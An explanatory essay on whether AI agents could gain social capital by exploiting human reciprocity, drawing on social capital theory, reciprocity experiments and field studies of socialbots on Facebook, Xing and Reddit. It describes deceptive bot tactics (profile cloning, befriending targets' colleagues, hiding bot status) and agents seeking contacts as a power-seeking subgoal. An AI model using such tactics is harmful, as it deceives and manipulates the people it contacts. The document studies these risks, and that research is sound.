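# How AI agents could accumulate social capital by exploiting human reciprocity norms

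## The claim and the ideas behind it

In July 2010, a program that collected data from aNobii, a social network for book lovers, began to leave a visible trace on every profile it opened. Its own profile was empty, and until November 2011 it only visited other people's pages. *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (Aiello, Deplano and colleagues, 2014) reports that by the end of its run, 1,263 people had written it 2,435 public messages.

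People tend to return greetings, favours and friend requests. The rule behind this habit, which sociologists call the norm of reciprocity, is that people should return benefits and not harm those who gave them. Software makes it very easy to send greetings and do small favours, and since 2010 researchers have released bots among ordinary users of social networks to see how people respond. The worry is that an AI agent (roughly, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps) could use this habit to build relationships and then benefit from them, much as a well-connected person does. The argument has five steps.

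1. Contact: the account does something that a person notices, such as visiting a page, liking a post or sending a message.
2. Connection: the person responds in a way that the platform records, for instance by accepting a friend request or following back.
3. Trust: the person becomes willing to make themselves vulnerable to the account, expecting it to act well. They might tell it something private.
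4. Influence: the account causes a change in what the person believes or does.
5. Resources: the account, or whoever runs it, obtains something usable, such as money, information or an introduction.

The steps usually happen in this order, but some cases skip one. Aiello and colleagues treated trust, popularity and influence as separate because they wanted to know whether an account that nobody had reason to trust could still become popular and influential. Even so, separating the steps is useful, because evidence for one is only weak evidence for the next. For example, a thousand messages on a bot's page show that people noticed it and answered, but not that anyone would have trusted it enough to lend it money.

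### What social capital means

Social capital is a metaphor from economics. In *Bowling Alone*, a study of the decline of American community life, Putnam compares social contacts to a screwdriver (physical capital) and a college education (human capital), because all three can make a person more productive. By Putnam's count, people independently invented the term at least six times in the twentieth century. The first known use was in 1916, by L. J. Hanifan, a supervisor of rural schools in West Virginia. Later writers have meant rather different things by it, and the differences matter when an AI agent is the one with the social contacts.

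According to *Social Capital*, a review of the field by Portes (1998), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu produced the first systematic modern analysis of social capital. He defined it as the sum of the actual or potential resources that come with a lasting network of mutual acquaintance. Its two parts are the relationship that lets someone make a claim on their associates' resources, and the amount and quality of those resources. People have to build such networks by investing time and money. The returns are uncertain because nobody specifies what the other side owes or when, and the other side may never reciprocate.

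*Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) defines social capital by its function, as any feature of a social structure that helps the people inside it do what they otherwise could not. Coleman's best-known example is the wholesale diamond trade in New York, where one merchant will hand another a bag of stones to examine in private, with no formal insurance against theft or substitution. The merchants belong to one closely intermarried religious community, so a thief would lose ties to family and congregation as well as the business.

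Coleman also explained how favours turn into capital. When A does something for B and trusts B to reciprocate, B takes on an obligation, which Coleman likens to a credit slip that A holds. Someone with many slips can call them in when they need help, unless their trust was misplaced and the favours won't be returned.

Favours can build social capital because the people who receive them feel obliged to return them, which is why cheap automation looks dangerous. An account that does ten thousand small favours a day might end up with ten thousand people in its debt, though it is less clear whether they would honour those obligations. Coleman noted that obligations often do not carry over from one kind of activity to another, so a returned "like" may settle the debt in full. Portes's description of the same mechanism is more favourable to a manipulator, since people may repay a favour in a different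 form and at no set time. Much of the dispute about bots is over which description fits an obligation towards an unfamiliar account.

Putnam's definition of social capital includes both networks and the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that grow out of them. In this view, networks bring mutual obligations and are "not interesting as mere 'contacts'". Putnam separates specific reciprocity (I do this for you if you do that for me) from generalised reciprocity, where people help without expecting anything back from that particular person, confident that somebody else will help them later. Generalised reciprocity benefits everyone in a community, including bystanders. A bot that relies on strangers' help and never does a real favour is therefore using up something that belongs to other people. Putnam also says that social capital can serve terrible ends, citing the friends who helped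 Timothy McVeigh bomb a federal building in Oklahoma City.

The sociologist Nan Lin thought that much of this confused causes with effects. In *Building a Network Theory of Social Capital*, Lin (1999) objects that Coleman's definition is circular, because if ties count as social capital only when they work, nobody can test whether social capital works. Lin also keeps trust and norms out of the definition, since they may produce good networks or result from them. Lin instead defines social capital as resources in a social structure that people can reach or use when they act for a purpose. Lin lists four reasons why such resources help. Contacts pass on information and speak up for a person to whoever is making a decision. Their backing also serves as a credential, and their recognition supports the person's sense of worth and claim to resources.

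A definition close to Lin's is the most useful for judging an automated account. Social capital is the resources that a person or account can obtain through its relationships, such as information, introductions, help, money and endorsements. A person who has never asked for help may still have plenty of social capital, because the definition counts resources that are available but unused. It also treats trust as a separate step that needs its own evidence. Portes recommends distinguishing the holder of social capital, the people who agree to the holder's requests, and the resources themselves. With a bot, the holder is ambiguous because the account makes the request but someone else may receive the resources.

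Coleman's and Lin's theories suggest different prospects for a bot. If Coleman is right that trust depends on a closed community that can punish cheats, as among the diamond merchants, a new account should do badly because it has no family or congregation to lose. Lin denies that closure is necessary. He argues that dense networks are good for keeping what one has, but that bridges, meaning ties between otherwise separate circles, are often more helpful for getting something new. On that view, an account with many shallow ties across many circles could do quite well at collecting information, even if nobody would trust it with valuables.

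### Five thousand followers and five colleagues

Suppose one account has 5,000 followers, nearly all of whom followed back out of habit, and another has five colleagues who have worked with its owner for years. If we measure social capital by counting connections, the first account has a thousand times as much as the second.

Bourdieu measured social capital by the size of the network and the capital that its members possess. Lin points out that this makes sense only if all the members keep up strong, reciprocal relations, so that the strength of each relation can be ignored. It can't be ignored among followers, so a rough fix is to weight what each contact could supply, v, by the chance that the contact would supply it if asked, p. Social capital is then roughly the sum of p × v over all contacts.

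Suppose each of five colleagues could provide help worth $1,000 and would agree half the time. The expected value of their help is 5 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $2,500. If each of 5,000 followers could spare $20, the expected value of their help is zero if none would agree and $10 if one in ten thousand would.

A large enough following can still be worth more than the five colleagues. If one follower in a hundred would pay, the 5,000 are worth $1,000, and 12,500 would match the colleagues. That is a lot of acquaintances for a person to keep up with, but software may only need time to gather them. So the argument about bots depends heavily on p, which a follower count does not measure. A large following may also have some value in itself, because strangers can take it for a credential of the kind Lin describes.

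Lin's measurement methods reflect the same point, because they show which resources people can reach or have used, and a count of ties shows neither. One method, the position generator, asks people whether they know anyone on first-name terms in each of a list of jobs, which shows what resources they could reach. Looking at who actually helped someone, for example in a job search, shows what resources that person used.

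### Bots, agents and the people who run them

A socialbot is an automated account designed to pass for a human user of a social network. Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran an experiment with 102 socialbots on Facebook in 2011. Their paper, *The Socialbot Network*, says this stealth distinguishes socialbots from spambots and from self-declared bots, such as those that post weather forecasts.

The operator, which security researchers also call a "botherder", is the person or organisation that runs an automated account and sets its goals. The persona is the identity the account presents, including its name, history and manner. One operator may run hundreds of personas. A tie is a recorded relation between two accounts. Ties vary by platform. Both sides must consent to a Facebook friendship, a Twitter follow runs in one direction, and aNobii members could link to anyone without asking.

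Definitions of "AI agent" vary. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, looked for four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that the system does most of a task without continuous input from its user;
- goal complexity, meaning that it can take a broad objective such as "make money" and break it into subgoals;
- interaction with its environment through tools, so that it changes things and does not merely converse;
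- generality, meaning that it copes with vague instructions and new tasks.

Nearly all the agents in the index run on one of three families of language models, which produce text in reply to text.

Socialbots and AI agents are partly overlapping categories. A simple script that runs a fake profile is a socialbot but not an AI agent, and an AI agent that discloses that it is a machine is not a socialbot. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents they examined do not disclose this by default, either to their users or to third parties. An agent that writes to strangers on its user's behalf could therefore pass for a person without anyone having planned to deceive them. Something similar happened on aNobii, where many members took a bot for a person even though it had no human persona.

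### From scripts to language models

The bots that researchers released between 2010 and 2016 mostly followed scripts. Each account in Boshmaf and colleagues' network could carry out four basic operations: read from a profile, write to a profile, make a connection and break a connection. A controller switched the bot between active and dormant states. The bot might post random text copied from the web as a status update. Any strategy came from the researchers and from a central program that sent commands. The aNobii crawler, which visited the site's profiles about every two weeks, was simpler still. Bots like these can start an exchange but can't sustain it.

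Agents built on language models can read what a person has written, reply to it and, with the right software, remember it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a 2025 survey, distinguishes memory within a single task from memory that lasts across tasks. The lasting kind matters for relationships. If a woman mentions in May that her daughter has exams in June, an agent that stores the remark can retrieve it in July and ask how the exams went. Among people, a question like that counts as a small kindness and invites one in return.

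*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when one operator runs many such agents together. Older coordinated campaigns relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts, so their accounts behaved alike enough for detectors to catch them. A swarm of agents runs around the clock with little human oversight, keeps persistent identities, varies its tone and adapts to the responses it gets. Bourdieu observed that networks take sustained effort. That effort used to limit fraud, because every false friendship took somebody hours of attention, but agents now do much of that work.

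How much of this is already happening is uncertain. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) similarly reports that the components, including memory and consistent personas, are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Schroeder and colleagues also note growing public scepticism towards unverified content, which may make strangers harder to befriend than they were in 2011. Agents could therefore achieve more or less now than the scripted bots did.

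### Three separate questions

Discussions of the danger often fail to separate three questions: whether people respond to automated accounts, whether those responses have any value, and whether an AI system would seek them without being told to. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

Field experiments take place in a real setting, often with people who do not know they are being studied. They are well suited to showing whether people respond, because researchers can send requests and count the replies.

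The worth of a response is harder to establish, and volume is a poor guide to it. Schroeder and colleagues cite the 2016 Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which people ran by hand through many accounts. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. This does not prove that the campaign failed, because it also aimed to spread distrust. To find out what the responses to a bot are worth, somebody would have to ask its contacts for something and see what they gave.

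Counting accepted friend requests cannot show whether an AI system would seek social capital unprompted. "Unprompted" is also ambiguous. An agent may befriend people because its operator told it to, or because it was told to make money and adopted making friends as a subgoal. It may also gather contacts that its task does not call for, because contacts help with many possible goals, which is what researchers mean by power-seeking. Saying that an agent "seeks" something need not imply human-like intentions. Staufer and colleagues use such words as shorthand for computational processes.

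If people reciprocate toward AI agents and their response is valuable, fraudsters and governments have a use for these agents even if no AI system ever seeks friends for itself. If the response is worth almost nothing, an agent that did seek friends would gain little.

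## Reciprocity, and whether people extend it to machines

The sociologist Alvin Gouldner suspected that the norm of reciprocity is about as universal as the incest taboo. In *La norma de reciprocidad*, the Spanish edition of an English essay, Gouldner (1960) wrote that the norm requires people to help their benefactors and not to harm them. He contrasted these duties with those that come with a position, such as being a parent or a doctor. Duties of reciprocity arise from past conduct, so we can owe something to a person we have no other connection with. This makes the norm useful to strangers, and read literally, it doesn't require them to be human.

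But the debt varies in size. Gouldner thought it depended on how badly the recipient needed the help, the giver's resources and motives, and whether the giver acted freely. Someone who spends their last savings on a friend's medical bill, and wants nothing in return, creates a very large debt. A program that "likes" ten thousand posts a day should create very little, because each like takes almost no effort and the program hasn't singled anyone out. A recipient will probably value the same like more if they believe a person read the post and enjoyed it. So even before looking at any experiments, there is some reason to expect people to give a bot more in return when they take it for a human.

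Coleman and Portes differ over how readily people repay a favour in another form, and Gouldner treated this as a question for research. Gouldner also warned against a "Pollyanna fallacy", the assumption that people who receive benefits will always be grateful and repay them.

Reciprocity can also take different forms. In direct reciprocity, Ana helps Ben and Ben later helps Ana. In indirect reciprocity, Carla helps Ana because she has heard that Ana helps people. When Ben pays a favour forward, he responds to Ana's help by helping Dev, and Ana gets nothing. *Roots of reciprocity* (Simpson, Harrell and colleagues, 2018) treats indirect reciprocity and paying forward as separate mechanisms, the first based on reputation and the second on gratitude. Four experiments supported this account.

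Direct reciprocity is the obvious kind for a bot to exploit, since people return the favour to the account that did it. Indirect reciprocity could be more useful, because an account with a public record of generosity might get help from thousands of people it has never dealt with. Paying forward is of little use to a single account, though an operator with many accounts might collect some of what people pass on.

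### Experiments between people

In 1971 the psychologist Dennis Regan tested whether a small, unrequested gift would make people more likely to agree to a request. Propaganda for Change's *Cheers to that. The Reciprocity effect in action* (2015), a blog post from a psychology course at the University of Warwick, describes the procedure. Each of 81 men at Stanford rated paintings alongside Regan's accomplice, who posed as another participant. During a break the accomplice left the room and returned either with two bottles of Coke, one of which he gave to the participant, or with nothing. In another version the experimenter brought both men a Coke, so the participant got the same drink but owed the accomplice nothing. The accomplice then asked the participant to buy raffle tickets in aid of a new school gym.

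Men who got a Coke from the accomplice bought 1.73 tickets on average, compared with 0.92 among those who got no drink and 1.08 among those who got one from the experimenter. The accomplice's gift added 0.81 tickets, while the same drink from the experimenter added only 0.16, so a good mood can't explain much of the effect.

Regan also varied how likeable the accomplice was, by letting the participant overhear him answer a telephone politely or rudely. Men bought slightly more tickets from the polite accomplice, but the difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that people may repay favours even to someone they dislike. Shaw came to the opposite view in a master's thesis, *The Effects of Liking and Obligation on Compliance* (2008). In Shaw's experiments, an accomplice walked a student to a relocated laboratory and asked for help shelving some books afterwards. Shaw varied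 how likeable the accomplice seemed by having the accomplice bump into somebody on arrival and apologise, swear or say nothing.

Shaw concluded from three experiments that no amount of obligation will make people comply if they dislike the person who did the favour. The evidence is mixed. In the first experiment, which had 20 students in each group, an apology made students more likely to come back and help, but swearing did not make them less likely to, perhaps because many of them laughed at the insult. Shaw also suggests that a favour may create no sense of debt if the giver would have done it for anybody, which would be a serious problem for software that does favours for large numbers of people.

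Regan's participants had met the man who gave them a drink, but some people reciprocate even with strangers they have never met. In a study published in 1976, the sociologists Phillip Kunz and Michael Woolcott posted Christmas cards to 578 strangers whose names they took from the Chicago city directory. According to Scientific American's *I’ll Show You My Holiday Card If You Show Me Yours*, 117 of them (20%) sent something back, including pictures of their children and pets and letters several pages long. Six people wrote to ask how they knew the senders. High-quality cards drew replies from 30% of recipients and plain ones from 15%. Cards from "Dr. and Mrs. Kunz" drew replies from 26%, and cards from "Phil and Joyce" from 15%.

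Kunz and Woolcott studied what affected the response rate and never claimed to be testing reciprocity. Their results still fit Gouldner's account fairly well, since a better card looks like a bigger favour. The results also suggest that people respond to signs of status, which an automated account can easily invent.

The 20% figure may be out of date. Discover's *Only 2% of People Will Return a Christmas Card From a Stranger* reports that Kunz got the same rate again in 2000. But when Meier (2016), in *Bah Humbug*, sent cards to 755 strangers, only 2% replied. Meier then asked 494 people how they would react to such a card. Those who found it more suspicious or threatening said they were less likely to reply, and so did those who used email more. These correlations between questionnaire answers don't establish why so few people replied to the actual cards. If suspicion is the reason, bots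 that approach strangers today face a much warier public than Kunz did in the 1970s.

Returning a Christmas card costs very little, but *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) tested reciprocity with larger sums of money. In its trust game, two strangers start with $10 each. The sender can give any part of their $10 to the recipient, and the experimenters triple the amount given. The recipient then decides how much to return. If the sender gives x dollars and the recipient returns y, the sender ends up with 10 − x + y and the recipient with 10 + 3x − y.

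| Sender gives | Recipient gets | Recipient returns | Sender ends with | Recipient ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| $5 | $15 | $0 | $5 | $25 |
| $5 | $15 | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| $5 | $15 | $7.50 | $12.50 | $17.50 |
| $10 | $30 | $0 | $0 | $40 |

Every dollar the sender gives makes the pair $2 richer, but the sender gains only if the recipient returns more than a third of what they receive. A purely selfish recipient would return nothing, so a sender who expected this would give nothing, and both would go home with $10. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* explains that the participants played only once and their decisions were completely anonymous. They therefore had no reputation to protect.

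Thirty of the 32 senders gave something, and the average was $5.16, according to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021). Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour and that people take it into account when they trust an anonymous stranger. But the senders lost money on average, and many later experiments have found the same (Ashraf et al., 2006, *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*).

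An automated account could be on either side of this game. As a sender, it would do favours in the hope of getting more back, and the senders' losses suggest that this tends to lose money when favours are expensive. A bot's favours cost almost nothing, so it could gain even if recipients gave little back. As a recipient, it would not need to do any favours, since the senders gave about half of their money to somebody who had done nothing for them.

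### Computers as social actors

Everyone in these experiments thought they were dealing with other people. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues began to argue that computers are social actors, meaning that people often apply social rules to things they know are machines. In *How users reciprocate to computers* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Nass had people work with a computer, then gave them a chance to do tedious work for that computer or another. People whose computer had been helpful did more work for it than for a different one, and they didn't have to mistake it for a human to do so. The comparison resembles Regan's, where a Coke counted for more if it came from the person who later asked for something.

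Later experiments found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues had people play economic games with either a person or an AI agent. Players expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they cooperated with it less and exploited it more. They did so because they felt less need to return the AI's cooperation, not because they distrusted it.

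*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on disclosure using a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can do better by cheating. The researchers told some players the truth about whether their partner was a bot and misled others. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players knew they were bots. Players stayed biased against the bots over many rounds, even though the bots cooperated.

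People can feel differently about machines and humans even when they trust both similarly with money. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2020) found that people in a trust game felt less gratitude, anger and guilt about a bot's decisions than about a human's, and described trust in humans and robots as "economically similar but emotionally different". Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*.

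Other experiments suggest that people apply the norm to machines in a weaker form. *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (Dolan, 2023) describes a series that Kinga Makovi and colleagues ran with 7,917 people. Participants took roles in a small artificial society. Some could share money with a beneficiary, some could punish people who refused to share, and some decided whom to trust. Labels and pictures identified the bots. People who shared with a bot gained some trust, but less than people who shared with a human. Bots that shared also gained less trust than humans who shared.

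Participants understood that bots have no use for money, but they acted as though bots did. The researchers suspect that kindness to a bot is partly a signal to other humans. They found that trust generally rose more when they told participants that most people supported sharing. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the researchers, thought this was a better way to encourage cooperation with bots than making them look human. An operator with bad intentions could also use this method, without deceiving anyone about what the bot is.

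Reputation does less for a bot than for a person. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human-bot and human-human networks*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) found in one experiment that people in a network where they could earn help by helping others were less generous when they knew bots were present. In another experiment, people met a bot or a human just once. They were less willing to help the bot, even when helping would improve their own reputation and even when the bot had a record of helping humans. They were also less willing to help someone who had helped a bot than someone who had helped a person. Harrell and Traeger think this is because people do not believe bots deserve help in the way humans do. If so, a declared bot could help people publicly for years and get relatively little in return.

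### When hiding does not help

Hiding that a bot is a bot can also keep it from benefiting from its good behaviour. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues changed the trust game so that two candidates competed for the money of the sender, called the "selector". The selector could keep 10 points or invest them in one of the candidates. Invested points tripled, and the chosen candidate returned some part of the 30. Before deciding, the selector could send each candidate a question. In the mixed groups, half of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, and the researchers did not tell the players that any bots were involved.

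The bots returned 19.1 points on average, while the human candidates in the same groups returned 11.4, so a selector gained nearly 8 extra points by choosing a bot. Yet selectors who invested chose humans 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They could have told the two apart by message length, which averaged 120 characters for bots and 48 for humans.

The selectors' expectations explain the mistake. They expected only 13.7 points from bots. Their estimate for humans was roughly accurate in the first round, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans too, although humans were then returning 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors had attributed the bots' kindness to humans.

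The researchers then repeated the game with every player labelled as human or bot. Selectors avoided the bots at first, but over ten rounds they learned that bots were good partners, and the bots overtook their human competitors. This suggests that automated accounts do not always gain by hiding what they are.

Two features of the game make this result less of a problem for the argument. First, players met a different group every round, so they could learn about bots in general but could not get to know a particular one. On a social network, an account keeps its name, and people would credit a hidden bot's good deeds to its persona. Second, the selectors stood to profit from their choice, so they could have picked the partner who paid best without feeling any obligation.

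### Awards on Reddit

Makovi told Dolan that it remained to be seen whether people would act differently with bots in the field. She, Oda and their colleagues then tested this on Reddit for the 2026 paper. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave small awards to users of 12 large discussion communities, called subreddits, on general subjects such as personal finance, books and travel tips. Their software screened out sensitive topics and selected 2,442 recent posts and comments of reasonable length, by relatively inexperienced users, that had attracted little attention so far.

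The researchers assigned these at random to nine conditions, with 263 to 275 contributions in each. In the control condition they did nothing. In the other eight they gave the author an award that cost $1 and appeared as a badge below the contribution, along with a private message. Half of these conditions used an account that looked like an ordinary user's and opened with "Hi, Reddit stranger". The other half used an account that opened with "I'm a bot, beep boop". Each account gave one of four reasons for the award:

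- it liked the author's clear reasoning and logic;
- it liked the author's emotional tone and empathy;
- it liked the author's moral intuition and integrity;
- the post had won that day's lottery.

The same automated procedure ran both accounts, so they differed only in whether recipients thought they were dealing with a bot or a human. None of the praise reflected what the recipient had written. Oda and colleagues expected the bot account to have more influence when it cited logic or a lottery, and the supposedly human account to have more when it cited emotion or morality.

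Many recipients wrote back privately, usually to express thanks, and they were significantly more likely to write to the apparent human than to the bot. The paper charts the reply rates but doesn't give the percentages. Replies to the bot were too rare for the researchers to compare its four messages. Among people who heard from the "human", lottery winners replied less often than those praised for their logic (p = 0.003) or their morality (p = 0.038). This fits Shaw's suggestion about favours that the giver would do for anybody, because a lottery prize doesn't reflect the giver's opinion of the winner.

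In the 12 hours after the awards, none of the eight groups posted significantly more than the control group. Those who received the bot's lottery award posted less (p = 0.027), wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009) and used less positive language (p = 0.037). The only apparent benefit was to people whose morality the "human" had praised, who got more votes on their next contributions (p = 0.048) but did not write more.

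These p-values need some care. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the award had no effect, and anyone who makes dozens of comparisons will get some p-values below 0.05 by luck. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for this with the Holm-Bonferroni method, but they reported uncorrected values after finding mostly null results and an apparent backfire.

The bot lottery result would not have been significant after a Holm-Bonferroni correction, which starts by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Even if we count only the eight comparisons with the control group for total words, the threshold is 0.05/8, or 0.00625, and the bot lottery's p-value was 0.009. The extra votes for morally praised users also disappear under stricter tests, as the researchers acknowledge. So the backfire is little more than a reason to run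 another experiment.

The finding that activity did not increase is also uncertain. In an earlier Reddit experiment with a larger sample, anonymous awards did increase people's efforts. Reddit has since overhauled its award system, and many recipients in the later experiment may not have noticed the award or read the message. Oda and colleagues also speculate that AI agents and aggressive monetisation have made users more cynical.

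The difference in replies matters most for an operator, because a private conversation could lead to a request for something more. But it may overstate the difference in how obliged people felt. Someone can be pleased with an award from a bot and still see no point in thanking it, since they may assume nobody will read the message.

The experiment also stopped at the first exchange. The researchers considered having GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, leave a public comment with each award, but found its comments generic and repetitive. Current models write much better, and an agent could follow up on a thank-you message, which these accounts never did.

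### How much depends on concealment

If people return fewer favours to machines, then exploiting reciprocity should depend largely on people not knowing they are dealing with one. The Reddit replies support this directly, since only the label differed, and so does the loss of cooperation that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues observed. Laws that require bots to identify themselves would then remove much of the danger, including the danger from accounts that, like the aNobii bot, pass for people without claiming to be human.

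A declared bot could also make up for a weaker response by sending more greetings. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people answer a greeting from an apparent human and 5% answer one from a declared bot. The declared bot needs to send four times as many greetings to get the same number of answers, which is easy for software. This works only if some people will still give a known bot what it asks for.

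Agents can also win people over without relying on reciprocity. In Jiang and colleagues' game, bots labelled as bots attracted investment because they paid well. An agent that discloses it is an AI might likewise get money or access by being reliably useful, without anyone feeling that they owed it a favour.

Bots may be gaining less by posing as humans. Six months into the Reddit experiment, two of the "human" accounts received shadow bans, which hide an account's activity from other users without telling its owner. The low response to Meier's Christmas cards suggests that even human strangers may get little in return. If people become less generous whenever they know bots are around, as Harrell and Traeger found, widespread suspicion would hurt hidden bots along with everyone else.

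The concealment argument would be much weaker if a known machine could get large favours from people about as easily as a person can. Companion apps are the obvious place to look for evidence. Replika, for example, is openly an AI, and some of its users describe it as a friend or a romantic partner. The experiments above involve strangers who exchange one small favour or play a limited number of rounds. A companion app may talk to the same person every day for a year and comfort them when they are miserable, and Gouldner thought that help creates a larger debt when the recipient badly needs it.

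People get attached to cars and houses without feeling that they owe them anything, so attachment alone would not refute the argument. A better test would be to have a long-standing AI companion ask its user for a substantial favor, such as an introduction to a friend or an hour of tedious work. Researchers could then compare how often users say yes to the companion and to a human friend. If the rates were similar, disclosure would still offer some protection against bots that approach strangers, but very little against a machine that someone already knows and likes.

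## Connection: who accepts a request from a bot

Accepting a friend request takes one click, so it is a much smaller favour than making an introduction or doing an hour of tedious work. It is also easy to count. A connection is a tie that both sides agree to, such as a Facebook friendship or a contact on Xing, a network for professionals. The nearest equivalent on Twitter (now X) is a follow that the other person returns.

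The usual measure is the acceptance rate, the share of requests that recipients accept. If a bot sends 200 requests and 50 people accept, the rate is 25%. The rate does not distinguish people who refused the request from people who never saw it.

### 102 bots on Facebook

Boshmaf and colleagues chose Facebook for their 102 socialbots partly because it looked difficult, since people mostly used it to keep up with friends and family, not to meet strangers. The researchers made 49 male and 53 female profiles, using the kind of attractive photographs that had worked in earlier scams. The bots first befriended one another so that none looked friendless, and then ran for eight weeks.

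In the first stage, the bots sent friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen Facebook users who didn't know about the experiment, and 976 (19.3%) accepted. Female profiles had 595 of 2,662 requests accepted (22.3%), compared with 381 of 2,391 (15.9%) for male profiles. About 86% of those who accepted did so within three days. The sample excluded anyone who hid their list of friends or had none. People who hide their friends are presumably warier of strangers, so the acceptance rate among all Facebook users may have been lower.

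Over the next six weeks the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, so each recipient had at least one friend in common with the bot that approached them. More than half accepted, and the acceptance rate rose with the number of mutual friends, up to about 80%.

Accounts of the experiment disagree about the figure for this second stage. One copy of the paper gives 1,921 acceptances, or 54.6%. The Register's *Army of 'socialbots' steal gigabytes of Facebook user data* gives 2,079, or about 59%. Both the paper and the slides from a lecture by Boshmaf and colleagues give an overall total of 3,055 acceptances from 8,570 requests. The higher figure matches that total exactly when added to the 976 acceptances from the first stage. The acceptance rate was therefore probably 59.1% for the second stage and 35.6% for the whole experiment.

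The bots also received 331 unsolicited friend requests from friends of their new friends, a small number given that this group included more than a million people. About 86% of the bots gained 50 friends or fewer each, and together they accounted for 70% of all connections, so most connections did not come from a few exceptionally appealing profiles.

Facebook blocked 20 of the accounts, all of them female, after users reported them as spam. The female profiles therefore drew more complaints as well as more acceptances. Boshmaf and colleagues saw no evidence that Facebook's automatic defences had detected an organised campaign. Facebook told The Register that the bots had been unrealistically successful because they used a trusted university address, and that its defences did better according to its own records, though it gave no figure. This objection is mainly about how long the bots survived,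 and much less about why people accepted their requests.

### Requests from friends and near-colleagues

People are much more likely to accept a request that appears to come from someone they know. Boshmaf and colleagues compare their results with an experiment that Bilge and colleagues published in 2009. With the permission of five Facebook users, Bilge's group made a second profile for each, using the same name and picture, and sent requests to that user's friends. They also sent the same 705 people requests from five invented profiles. Each cloned profile had an acceptance rate above 60%, and one reached 90%. Four of the invented profiles stayed below 30%, and the fifth, which had a picture of a good-looking woman, reached 40%.

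Because the same people received both kinds of request, differences between cautious and careless users can't explain the gap. The clones did better because of relationships the real owners had built, so they were using someone else's social capital. In a smaller test, Bilge's group copied five people's Xing profiles to LinkedIn, and 44 of the 78 contacts they approached there accepted. Four people warned the owner of a cloned account that something was wrong, but most people who became suspicious had already accepted.

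The group then sent their new contacts an impersonal message with a suspicious-looking link. About half of the recipients clicked on it, whether it came from a clone or from an invented stranger. The similar click rates do not mean that people trusted strangers as much as friends, because only those who had already accepted a stranger could receive a link from one, and they were probably less cautious than the rest.

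*The Security of Organizations and Individuals in Online Social Networks* (Elyashar, 2016) describes two studies of bots that targeted employees of particular companies. To look like established users, the bots first befriended strangers who had very many contacts. In the first study, three Facebook bots then sent friend requests to employees of three companies, and about half accepted. These friendships let the bots see 7% to 14% more of each company's employees, and 8% to 22% more of the links among them, than an account with no friends could see.

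In the second study, Elyashar and his colleagues picked ten employees of each company at random as targets. A bot befriended as many of the targets' colleagues as it could before sending requests to the targets. On Facebook, five, seven and four of the ten targets at the three companies accepted. On Xing, two accepted at one company and six at another.

| Recipients | Requests | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
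|---|---|---|---|
| Random Facebook users (Boshmaf and colleagues) | 5,053 | 976 | 19.3% |
| Friends of those who accepted (Boshmaf and colleagues) | 3,517 | 2,079 | 59.1% |
| Facebook users with over 1,000 friends, one bot (Elyashar) | 58 | 33 | 56.9% |
| Xing users with over 400 contacts, five bots (Elyashar) | 453 | 284 | 62.7% |
| Employees of three companies on Facebook (Elyashar) | 289 | 142 | 49.1% |
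| Chosen targets on Facebook (Elyashar) | 30 | 16 | 53.3% |
| Chosen targets on Xing (Elyashar) | 20 | 8 | 40.0% |

The last two rows overstate the bots' success because they cover only the five that finished. The second study used nine bots, and Facebook and Xing blocked the other four before they could approach all their targets. But the rates may understate how often people accepted a request they had seen. One Xing bot sent 71 requests within a company and 10 people accepted, a rate of 14%. Of the other 61 people, 25 had shown no activity on the site, and excluding them raises the rate to 22%.

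Elyashar also suggests that targets become likely to accept a request once they share at least 17 friends with the bot, since seven out of ten such targets accepted. In an earlier study, the same group set the threshold at seven. I would not put much weight on either number.

Of the other 40 targets, 17 accepted (42.5%). If mutual friends made no difference, seven or more of those ten would still accept by chance about one time in nine.

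### Asking without giving

A Facebook friend request asks for something, and neither side gains a friend until the recipient agrees, so it is not obviously a benefit that calls for a return. In Regan's experiment, people received a Coke before being asked to buy raffle tickets, whereas the bots made their requests without doing a favour first. None of these studies compared people who had received a favour from a bot with people who had not, so none isolates the effect of owing something.

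The request may itself be a small gift because it compliments the recipient, and ignoring it may feel as rude as ignoring a greeting. This is plausible when the request comes from a neighbour, who might notice the snub and mention it, but a stranger's request puts much less pressure on the recipient.

Following someone on Twitter is closer to doing them a favour, because it adds to their follower count whether or not they respond. Some users write "followback" in their profiles to announce that they return follows. The bots in *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017) followed accounts that did this or had few followers, and after 24 hours they unfollowed anyone who had not followed them back. The bots built up a large following. This exchange is specific reciprocity in Putnam's sense, but it resembles barter more than gratitude, because neither side has to like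 the other or owes anything once both have followed.

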